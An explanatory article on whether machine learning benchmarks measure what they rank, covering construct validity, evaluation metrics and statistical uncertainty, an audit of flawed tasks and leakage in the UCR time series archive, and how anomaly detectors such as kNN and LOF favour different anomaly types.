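# Benchmark Validity in Machine Learning: When a Standard Dataset Fails to Measure the Capability It Ranks

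## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods or models. MNIST, a famous early benchmark, contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and a model's score is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Most benchmarks come with a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, reorganised its AI funding after years of results that fell far short of what had been promised. Research teams then worked on narrow problems with shared public data, and evaluators tested their models on data the teams had not seen.

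A leaderboard records that one model scored higher than another on a particular set of test cases. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion from the score, for instance that the model reasons better or that a hospital should buy it. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that conclusion.

### From a capability to a ranking

Getting from a capability to a leaderboard takes several steps, and each requires a choice. Suppose a company wants software to notice when a water pump is starting to fail. The capability is anomaly detection. Psychologists call the property behind a test score a construct, meaning something that nobody can observe directly and that the test is supposed to reflect. Researchers turn the construct into a task, which in this case is to rate how unusual each of a pump's sensor readings is. They then gather items, the individual test cases, perhaps fifty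 recordings from fifty pumps. Engineers mark the stretches of the recordings where something was wrong, and these marks are the labels, or answer key. A scoring rule compares a method's output with the labels and produces a number for each recording. An aggregate, usually the mean, combines the fifty numbers into one, and sorting the methods by that number gives the ranking.

Image, language and coding benchmarks have the same links, though in some the comparison with an answer key is less direct. In a coding benchmark, the grader (whatever determines whether an answer counts as correct) is often a set of software tests run on the model's program.

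An anomaly detector takes a set of data points or a time series, usually unlabeled, and scores each point by how unusual it is. One simple detector scores a reading by its distance to the nearest other reading. Given the temperatures 20.1, 20.3, 19.9, 35.0 and 20.2, it returns 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 14.7 and 0.1. To turn these scores into alarms, the user picks a threshold and flags every reading that scores above it. A threshold of 1 flags only the fourth reading, while a threshold of 0.15 also flags the third. The detector is the same in both cases, so a benchmark score may partly measure someone's choice of threshold.

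### The common metrics

Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings and the engineers marked 10 of them as anomalous, a prevalence of 1%. A detector flags 20 readings, and 8 of those are among the 10. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8/20 or 0.40. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, 8/10 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.80}{0.40 + 0.80} \approx 0.53$$

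Plain accuracy is nearly useless at this prevalence. The detector classifies 986 of the 1,000 readings correctly, but a program that never flags anything gets 990 right.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of normal readings that the detector flags, as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal reading. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal readings score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5.

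The precision-recall curve comes from the same threshold sweep and plots precision against recall. The area under it is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each anomaly's position in the ranked list. In the example, the first anomaly has the top score, so precision there is 1. The second is third in the list, where precision is 2/3. The average is 0.83, which matches the ROC area only by coincidence in such a small example. Replacing each normal reading with a hundred copies of itself leaves the ROC area at 0.83 but lowers precision at the second anomaly to 2/102 and the precision-recall area to 0.51. The two metrics can therefore give rather different values for the same detector when anomalies are rare.

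Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same methods agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's coefficient compares the orderings pair by pair. If two benchmarks order four methods identically except that the top two are swapped, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient uses the squared differences in rank and gives 0.80 for the same swap. Because of the squaring, a large change in rank affects it disproportionately. If the first method drops to last and the others each move up one place, Kendall's coefficient is 0 and Spearman's is −0.2.

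### Three claims from one ranking

When detector A ranks above detector B, someone could make at least three claims. The weakest is that A beats B on this dataset. The second is that A is better at detecting anomalies in general. The third is that A will do well in use, on the company's own pumps, with its own staff answering the alarms. People easily slide from one claim to the next because the same score seems to support all three.

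Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use mathematics to illustrate how one result can prompt both narrow and broad claims. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, someone might infer that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first inference is a short step to something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, and anyone can check it by giving the system the textbook questions. The second is about a construct, which can't be measured directly. They argue that a benchmark too narrow to support the second claim may still be good evidence for the first.

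*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check whether benchmark scores predict the deployment outcomes that readers assume they do. For example, a pump-fault detector with an excellent F1 score may still raise its alarms too late for anyone to save the pump.

### Construct validity

The vocabulary for these problems comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a psychologist can justify saying that a test measures something like anxiety when no direct measure of anxiety exists to check it against. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally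 measure academic ambition. Test X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These further results could have contradicted the anxiety interpretation, but they support it and make ambition look less plausible.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence of this sort supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Four kinds of evidence recur in the literature:

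- Content evidence shows that the items are a fair sample of the domain, as when a test of pump faults covers the faults that pumps really have.
- Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree.
- Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not agree too well with measures of other constructs.
- Predictive evidence shows that the score forecasts a later outcome that people care about.

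Discriminant evidence is the least intuitive of the four. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe a "social intelligence" test. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching subtests of a general mental alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48. These figures gave little reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks.

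Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, written forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this view, no one can judge whether ImageNet is valid without first specifying what they want to conclude from its scores. Messick also named two faults, which can occur in the same test. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects scores. It can lower them, as when a history test is written in prose so dense that weak readers fail it, or raise them, as when clues in the format give the answer away.

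Specialists still disagree about how to organize the different kinds of validity evidence. Messick treated them all as part of construct validity, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate, partly because a modest claim about a criterion may not need a theory of any construct. Keeping them separate seems more practical for benchmarks, since a reader can still accept the modest claim when a more ambitious claim about a construct fails.

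### What each further claim requires

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn the psychologists' advice into explicit conditions for benchmarks. Their starting point is the score itself. For a model *f*, a test set *D* of inputs *x* with labels *y*, and a rule ℓ that measures the error on each item, the score is an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i,\, y_i) \in D} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

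A benchmark score measures a model's performance on the items in *D*. Researchers first want to know the expected error, which is the average error over all the data that could have come from the same source. Each further conclusion depends on additional conditions.

| Step | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score or rank holds for new items from the same source | The test data are independent of the model; the items are independent samples from one distribution; there are enough of them |
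| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general | The problem as posed captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score by a given rule | The rule reflects the real costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

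They also discuss a fifth step, from uniformly poor scores to the conclusion that no method could do better. This step requires a wide range of models, plenty of data and measurements of the features that matter.

Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, "A beats B on this dataset" requires nothing further if it refers only to the exact items tested, and three conditions if it covers new items of the same kind. "A beats B at the capability" also requires extrapolation and conceptualization, which raises the total to eight. Acting on that claim requires eleven. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all three would hold 73% of the time, all eight 43% and all eleven 31%. Real conditions hold by degrees and tend to fail together, and Freiesleben and Zezulka offer theirs as sufficient, so weaker ones will sometimes do. Still, the more conditions a claim requires,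 the less likely they are to all hold.

Freiesleben and Zezulka work through the steps for ImageNet, whose best-known contest asks models to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, which could mean that models got better at classifying images in general or only at ImageNet. When other researchers tested such models on newly collected photographs, accuracy dropped sharply but the order of the models stayed much the same. A study of 16 ImageNet models also found nearly the same order on other image benchmarks. The metric raises a separate doubt, because it gives a model five guesses per image and requires only one to match the label. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses that breed plus tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two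 objects visible in the street gets none. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better far more securely than claims about how often they err.

A claim that a score is useful for some purpose does not always depend on what construct the score measures. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as their scores on the block test predict how well they will work. A benchmark can likewise support a claim about use whatever it measures, but someone has to show that its scores predict the practical result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 23 language models' scores on four popular common-sense benchmarks predicted their results on eight further tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or spotting a physically impossible event. With model size and performance on unrelated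 benchmarks taken into account, the scores predicted results strongly and consistently on only two tasks, and poorly on sarcasm. Repaired versions of the benchmarks did not predict substantially better. The further tasks were small multiple-choice tests, one with 31 items, so even the two successes do not show that the benchmarks predict performance in real use.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between two very different ways. Researchers can learn a good deal about reliability from statistics.

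Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model that answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly then has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. If a second model scores 82% and the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because they tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on each question, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points. That is still too large to rule out chance with 1,000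 items, but the same gap on 4,000 items would be enough.

Those items have to be independent, though. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 items, made up of 250 questions that each appear in several languages. A model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, about what 700 independent items would give. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, give the share from that review as 16%. Rankings can be even less stable than scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives were going, resampling the test data changed the winner for predicting school grades more than half the time.

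Adding more questions of the same kind reduces sampling error, but not the error caused by testing an unintended skill. Suppose a model takes a history test written in dense prose. It knows the answers to 90% of the questions but misreads enough of them to score 80%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around its score is about 5 points wide. With 100,000, the interval runs from 79.8% to 80.2%. That is a very precise estimate of how well the model does at history and difficult reading together, but it is still 10 points below what the model knows about history. Closing that gap would require rewriting the questions.

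## Turning a capability into a test task

The first step in building a benchmark is to turn the capability into a task. If the task is not an instance of the capability, the score will not measure it, even with perfect labels and a sensible scoring rule. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers had monitored the vital signs of 52 pigs before and after an induced injury to find out whether the signals could reveal bleeding before it became critical. A widely used benchmark now includes the same recordings, but its task is to identify which pig produced each one.

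The benchmark is the UCR Time Series Classification Archive, which researchers at the University of California, Riverside introduced in 2002. Time series classification means assigning a label to a whole sequence of measurements, for instance deciding from a heartbeat trace whether the heart is healthy. The archive has grown from 16 datasets to 128, each with a fixed training set and test set. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, who maintain the archive, count at least a thousand published papers that have used it (*The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018).

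They made three datasets from the pig recordings, one each for airway pressure, arterial blood pressure and central venous pressure. For each pig, the training set contains the first 2,000 readings from before the injury and the first 2,000 from after it. The test set contains the next two blocks of 2,000 from each recording. Each dataset therefore has 104 training series, 208 test series and 52 classes, one per pig. Because a pig's series all have the same label whether or not it was bleeding, a classifier does best by ignoring the effects of bleeding, which the experimenters wanted to detect. The curators liked these datasets because they are hard to classify, with many classes, few examples of each, and examples that look different within a class.

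The medical task is quite different. Romero Zambrano, Guillame-Bert and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of hemorrhage by analyzing shapes of the arterial blood pressure waveforms*, looked for two patterns in the pressure signal. They put the probability that a subject was bleeding at 16% if neither pattern was present, 50% if one was and 92% if both were. A doctor could act on these probabilities, but does not need software to identify the patient attached to the monitor.

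### Tracing 128 datasets to their sources

Swelam and colleagues traced every dataset in the archive to its source and recorded the publication, the original study's task, what variable orders the series (time or something else, such as wavelength), where the archive's label came from, who split the data into training and test sets, and whether the two sets are independent. A dataset failed on task construction if the original study posed no real classification task, or if the archive's label differed from the one that study was interested in.

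Of the 128 datasets, 52 failed. The other 76 have a real prediction problem behind the label, but half of them are ordered sequences, such as the outline of a leaf or a chemical spectrum, with no trends or changes over time to detect. The remaining 38 datasets, or 30% of the archive, pose a real task on data sampled over time.

The 52 failures came about in four ways. The counts below add up to 57 because five datasets fall under two headings.

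| Mechanism | Datasets | Example | Purpose of the original data | Task in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata as label | 13 | ECGFiveDays | One person's heart recordings, with no documented classification task | Say which of two dates a heartbeat comes from |
| Instance identity as label | 14 | CinCECGTorso | Finding the location and extent of heart-attack damage | Say which of four people a recording comes from |
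| Task replacement | 13 | HouseTwenty | Monitoring a home's electricity use | Tell the whole house's consumption from the sum of two appliances |
| Toy source task | 17 | ShapeletSim | Demonstrating methods that search for short shapes | Say which of two shapes is hidden in noise |

The best-known toy task is GunPoint, which dates from 2003. Two actors at Riverside either drew a replica gun or pointed a finger, and each time series records the position of the actor's hand. Over a thousand papers have used it.

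The figure of 52 depends on a fairly strict rule. In the AllGestureWiimote datasets, for example, people made gestures with a game controller. The original task was to identify the user, but the archive labels the gesture instead. The datasets fail because the archive changed the task, even though recognising gestures is a sensible task for a controller. Swelam and colleagues acknowledge that a new label alone does not make a task invalid. But they were lenient with four datasets of undocumented origin, which they counted as real tasks.

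Language-model agents did much of the reading. One agent drafted each record, another checked it against the cited sources, and others derived the verdicts again from the records. The authors decided cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence, so a mistake shared by all the agents could have gone uncorrected. They published the record for each dataset, so anyone can check a verdict.

The archive's curators, Dau and colleagues, had already admitted part of this. They answer the complaint about poor provenance with "mea culpa" and explain that the archive began as a small project for one laboratory. They also say that it favours data that were easy to get. Brain scans would have been interesting, but the lab had no brain scanner, whereas it could produce any number of leaf and fish outlines with a camera or a cheap document scanner.

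Even the real tasks are simpler than the situations they come from, because someone has already cut the recordings into pieces that each contain one pattern. In the three Cricket datasets, every series is one of twelve umpire hand signals. Dau and colleagues concede that the umpire is not signalling for perhaps 99% of a match, and that a practical system would need a thirteenth class for everything else. If a classifier that is perfect on the benchmark is given 1,000 stretches of a match, of which 10 contain a signal, it will get the other 990 wrong because it has to assign one of the twelve signals to each. Cutting and aligning the data also puts the patterns at predictable positions, which may explain why scrambling the time order barely lowers accuracy on about a third of the equal-length datasets.

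Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018) tell users of the *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* that its data are in "a very contrived format" and that getting real data into that format is often much harder than the classification itself. A high score on the archive therefore doesn't measure this preparation, which may be most of the work.

### Test series that are not new

A test set should contain cases that the model has not seen. Swelam and colleagues found overlap between the training and test sets in 41 of the 128 datasets. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, the two sets share people, recordings or other sources that a fair test of the task would keep apart. Nobody has published the information needed to check another 65 datasets, so 41 is a minimum.

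PowerCons, where the task is to tell warm-season from cold-season electricity use, has the largest share of duplicates. Of its 180 test series, 67 (37%) also appear in the training set. They make little difference to the score, because MiniRocket, the classifier Swelam and colleagues used for this check, gets all 67 right but also gets 99.1% of the remaining series right. Duplicates matter more in Crop, a set of satellite measurements, although they make up only 16% of its test series. There MiniRocket scores 99.2% on the duplicates and 72.2% on the rest, or 76.6% overall. The leak may account for about 4 points of that score, or somewhat less if the duplicated series were easy anyway.

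Shared sources are harder to judge because their importance depends on the intended use. The archive contains two versions of a dataset in which four people make gestures while wearing a smartwatch. In the first, the training data come from one session with all four people and the test data from another session a few days later. In the second, two people supply the training data and the other two the test data. The curators' baseline, which copies the label of the most similar training series, has an error rate of 17.4% on the first version and 22.2% on the second. The two versions also use different recordings for training, so familiarity with the wearer may not explain the whole difference. Swelam and colleagues count the first version as leaking because they assume that the aim is to recognise gestures from new people, but it would be the better test for a watch that learns its owner's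 gestures.

The archive also contains some problems more than once. A recording with several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor, often appears as several datasets. The three pig datasets come from the same animals and the same injuries. Researchers who compare classifiers over the whole archive usually treat each dataset as an independent sample, so they count one experiment several times. Suppose classifier A beats classifier B on all three pig datasets, and B beats A on two unrelated ones. A wins 3–2 if every dataset counts, but B wins 2–1 if every experiment counts once. The translated questions in MGSM cause the same problem. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026), in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, keep the channels of a recording together. They count 133 of the 147 datasets in their archive as unique because some are variants of the same problem.

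### Undefined constructs and convenience samples

A time series classifier has a well-defined job, but language-model benchmarks often have vaguer targets, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and it can be hard to say whether a task is an instance of them. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 such benchmarks, gives an idea of how common this difficulty is. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Two reviewers separately answered the questions for 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

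The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. They judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. The appendix tallies differ slightly, with 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, so "about half" is safer than the exact figure.

When people disagree about how to define a capability, the definition a benchmark uses can change the ranking. Suppose one benchmark scores refusing to answer a chemistry question as harmless, and another scores it as a failure to help a student. A model that often refuses such questions will do well on the first and badly on the second, even though neither benchmark contains a wrong label.

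Another problem is convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they are easy to get, such as questions from an existing exam. The reviewers found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% randomly sampled any of their items from a defined set, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The review's example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so it barely tests how well a model handles large ones. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems with easy numbers and 60% of similar problems with awkward numbers, and its users give it equal numbers of each. It will answer 77.5% of their problems correctly, but it will score near 95% on an exam made up of easy numbers, however many questions the exam has.

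The reviewers also asked whether the claims in each paper were consistent with the paper's own definition. They answered yes for 435 and no for only 18, which suggests that the weak point is usually the definition or the choice of task. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and few used statistical tests to compare models. The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

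1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by checking whether models lose marks over the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test for leaked items and keep some items private.
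6. Report uncertainty, and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Explain why the task and the metric are evidence about the phenomenon.

The team tried these out on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models answer such questions, apart from likely leaks into training data. They are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators said its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic, but a single score does not show which of the two a model lacks.

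### Why no dataset can stand for general ability

Better definitions and sampling would improve tests of arithmetic or pump faults. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no such improvements can make a benchmark of general ability valid. Their title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted things and finally finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

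"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes as its main examples ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, which researchers have treated as measures of general progress in vision and language. It argues that any dataset is finite and reflects the purposes of the people who chose its tasks, collected its data and wrote its labels. A finite sample can still represent a larger population if someone can define that population and draw from it. An engineer can list the known faults of a pump and check that a test covers them, but nobody can list everything that counts as understanding language, so a set of language tasks has no defined population to represent. In practice, the items are "samples of convenience", chosen because they were available. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the builders choose them in the same way.

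A model's average score depends on the benchmark's mix of questions. Suppose model A scores 90% on grammar questions and 60% on dialogue, while model B scores 70% and 75%. If the benchmark has equal numbers of both, A leads by 75% to 72.5%. If it has twice as many dialogue questions, B leads by 73.3% to 70%. For a company building a chatbot, the chatbot's actual mix of work would determine the right weights. But "general language ability" gives no reason to prefer one mix to the other, so when the benchmark's designers choose a mix, they also decide which model counts as more generally able.

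One objection is that people use finite tests of general ability on each other. If performance on many different tasks rises and falls together, a modest sample of tasks may predict the rest, and it will matter little which tasks are chosen. This could also be true of AI models, but showing it requires evidence from tasks outside the benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans's common-sense benchmarks did poorly on such a test. The objection still limits the argument, which counts against reading an average as a measurement of general ability but not against treating it as one piece of evidence about that ability. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but object to the claims of generality that people attach to them.

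### What an artificial task can still show

Many researchers use benchmarks only to find out which of two algorithms works better, and the task may not need to be realistic for that. Swelam and colleagues grant that the UCR archive is still reasonable for comparing algorithms, and its history supports them. During the 1990s, most papers in the field tested a method on a single artificial dataset made by the method's inventors, which made it practically impossible to compare rival methods.

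An artificial task can work like a controlled experiment. Each time series in the synthetic dataset CBF contains one of three shapes in noise. A simple classifier that compares series point by point gets 14.8% of the test series wrong. If the comparison can stretch or compress the time axis to line the shapes up, the error falls to 0.4%. Telling these shapes apart has no practical use, but the result is still good evidence that flexible matching helps with data of this kind.

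A large collection of such artificial tasks can also expose a bad method. Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately silly one that discards the first quarter of every series. They made it look like an improvement by choosing 20 datasets on which it happened to help. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, however, it lowered the error by at least one percentage point on only 19.

A benchmark can show which method performs best without showing why. Several papers reported that wavelets, which describe a signal at several levels of detail, improve time series classification, and attributed the improvement to the multiple levels. Dau and colleagues found that wavelets cut the point-by-point error on CBF from 14.8% to 5%. Averaging neighbouring points also cut it to 5%, so the benefit probably came from smoothing out the noise. Someone who accepted the original explanation might have used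 wavelets on data where noise was not the problem.

The defence also does not cover claims about use. A classifier could rank first on the pig datasets by picking up stable features of each animal or of the recording equipment. Those features do not help detect bleeding, and a method that is good at ignoring the changes between a healthy and an injured pig might detect bleeding less well than its rivals. The average over the archive has the same problem, because it combines tasks like this one with real ones and does not show which kind a classifier did well on.

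The audit does not show how much this matters for choosing a classifier, because it examines the tasks but does not rank methods again without the artificial ones. If the leading classifiers kept their places on the 38 real temporal tasks, the other 90 datasets would have done little harm to the ranking. Even then, those 38 tasks use recordings already cut to size, and about a quarter of them have leaks of their own.

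## Anomaly types and what each detection method can find

An average over many datasets can mislead even when every task is real, which is not the case in the UCR archive. In anomaly detection, for example, each detector defines an unusual point differently, so it finds the anomalies that fit its definition and misses others. Which detector ranks first therefore depends on which anomalies the datasets contain.

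### Four types of anomaly

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four types of anomaly in tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature.

- A global anomaly is far from all the normal data, like a pump that runs much hotter than any other.
- A local anomaly is unusual only in comparison with the points near it. If small pumps draw between 1.0 and 1.4 amps and large ones between 11 and 19, a pump that draws 2.4 amps is suspicious. A gap of 1 amp would mean nothing among the large pumps.
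- A dependency anomaly breaks a relationship between features. If speed and current normally rise together, high speed with low current is anomalous, even though each value is ordinary on its own.
- Clustered anomalies resemble one another, as when the same worn part produces the same odd readings in thirty pumps.

The types can overlap. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, describe anomalies on several separate scales instead, so a single point can be both local and clustered.

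Most real datasets contain a mixture of anomaly types, and nobody has recorded which type each anomaly is. Han and colleagues therefore generated anomalies of known type. They removed the anomalies from a real dataset, fitted a statistical model to the normal points and used the model to generate new normal points. They then altered the model to generate anomalies of one type at a time.

| Type | How ADBench generates the anomalies | Setting |
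|---|---|---|
| Local | Model the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters (a Gaussian mixture) and multiply the covariance by α | α = 5 |
| Global | Draw each feature evenly from the range between α times its minimum and α times its maximum | α = 1.1 |
| Dependency | Model how the features depend on each other (with a vine copula), then draw each feature independently | None |
| Clustered | Multiply the mean of the normal data by α and generate points around the new mean | α = 5 |

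These settings determine how hard the anomalies are to find. Multiplying the covariance by 5 makes a cluster √5, or about 2.2, times as wide. With a single feature, 62% of the resulting local anomalies still fall inside the interval that holds 95% of the normal points. Global anomalies are much easier to spot. If a dataset has 20 features that each range symmetrically around zero, 85% of the global anomalies will have at least one value outside the range of the normal points. The method for generating clustered anomalies moves a group's centre from 2 to 10, but would not move a centre at zero.

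### How three detectors compute a score

The *k*-nearest-neighbour detector, or kNN, scores a point by its distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The simple temperature detector described earlier is the case *k* = 1. A given distance produces the same score anywhere in the data, so *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) classifies such detectors as global, in contrast to the local outlier factor.

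The local outlier factor (LOF) comes from Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, who wanted to give every object a degree of being an outlier rather than a yes or no. It compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The calculation starts from the distance *d*(*p*, *o*) between a point *p* and a neighbour *o*, but replaces it with *o*'s own *k*-th-neighbour distance if that is larger:

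$$\text{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\big(k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(p, o)\big)$$

The local density of *p* is one divided by the average of these distances over its set of nearest neighbours, *N*:

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left( \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p, o) \right)^{-1}$$

LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

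*Identification of Artifacts and Interesting Celestial Objects in LAMOST Spectral Survey* (2016) applies LOF to astronomical spectra. It treats a spectrum with an LOF value of about 1 as comparable with its neighbours, and one with a value considerably above 1 as an outlier.

The quantile check is far cruder. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) designed it as a trivial competitor in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*. For each feature, it finds the range that covers the middle 90% of the training values, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. A point's score is the share of its features that fall outside their ranges. A pump with 3 of its 20 features out of range scores 0.15.

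The pumps show how differently the three behave. Suppose five small pumps draw 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 amps, five large ones draw 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, and the suspicious pump draws 2.4. With *k* = 2, the scores are:

| Pumps | kNN distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Small pumps | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.67 to 1.25 |
| Suspicious pump | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Large pumps | 2 to 4 | 0.67 to 1.25 |

The kNN detector ranks every large pump as more anomalous than the faulty one, because large pumps are naturally far apart. LOF gives the faulty pump by far the highest score. The quantile check gives it zero because 2.4 is in the middle of the overall range. It flags the healthy pumps at 1.0 and 19 instead.

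Now suppose five more pumps develop an identical fault and draw 51.0, 51.1, 51.2, 51.3 and 51.4 amps. These readings have the same spacing as those of the small pumps, so kNN and LOF give both groups the same scores. The quantile check flags all five faulty pumps if its ranges come from healthy pumps. Raising *k* to 5 lets kNN detect them, because each has only four others nearby and its fifth neighbour is at least 32 amps away. LOF still gives them only about 1.3, because most of their neighbours are equally isolated.

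Suppose a pump's speed and current are each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and are always equal when the pump is healthy. A pump with speed 0.8 and current 0.2 is then a dependency anomaly. Each value is unremarkable on its own, so the pump's quantile score is zero. Both neighbour-based methods can detect the anomaly because the nearest healthy combination, 0.5 and 0.5, is 0.42 away. Detection would be harder with another fifty features, because ordinary variation in those could easily outweigh a distance of 0.42.

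### An anomaly in the middle of a ring

Röchner and colleagues give a simple case in which the quantile check fails completely, even though the anomaly is obvious on a plot. The 1,000 normal points form a ring between 0.8 and 1.0 from the origin, and the only anomaly is at the origin.

The anomaly is at least 0.8 away from the nearest normal point, whereas points in the ring are typically about 0.02 from their nearest neighbour. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore ranks the anomaly first by a wide margin. LOF also finds it, because its neighbours lie in a much denser region than it does.

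The quantile check treats the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately. The anomaly's coordinates are both zero, near the middle of their ranges, so it scores zero. About 20% of the normal points, those at the far left, right, top and bottom of the ring, have one extreme coordinate and score 0.5, while the other 80% also score zero. With ties counted as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.40, which is worse than chance. If the anomaly were at (2, 2) instead, both coordinates would be extreme and the check would rank it above every normal point. A benchmark made up of cases like that one could not be used to distinguish the quantile check from a detector that also models the ring's shape.

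### Clear winners by type, no winner overall

ADBench covers 57 datasets. Han and colleagues took 47 from earlier collections and built the other 10 from images and text. They trained 30 detectors with default settings on 70% of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated each experiment three times. Fourteen of the detectors are unsupervised, meaning they use no labels. None of the fourteen was significantly better than the others across the 57 datasets.

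On the generated anomalies, however, some methods clearly outperformed others. LOF was significantly better than the other unsupervised methods on local anomalies, and kNN was best on global ones. On dependency anomalies, kNN ranked first and LOF second. The one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, was best on clustered anomalies, where LOF did poorly.

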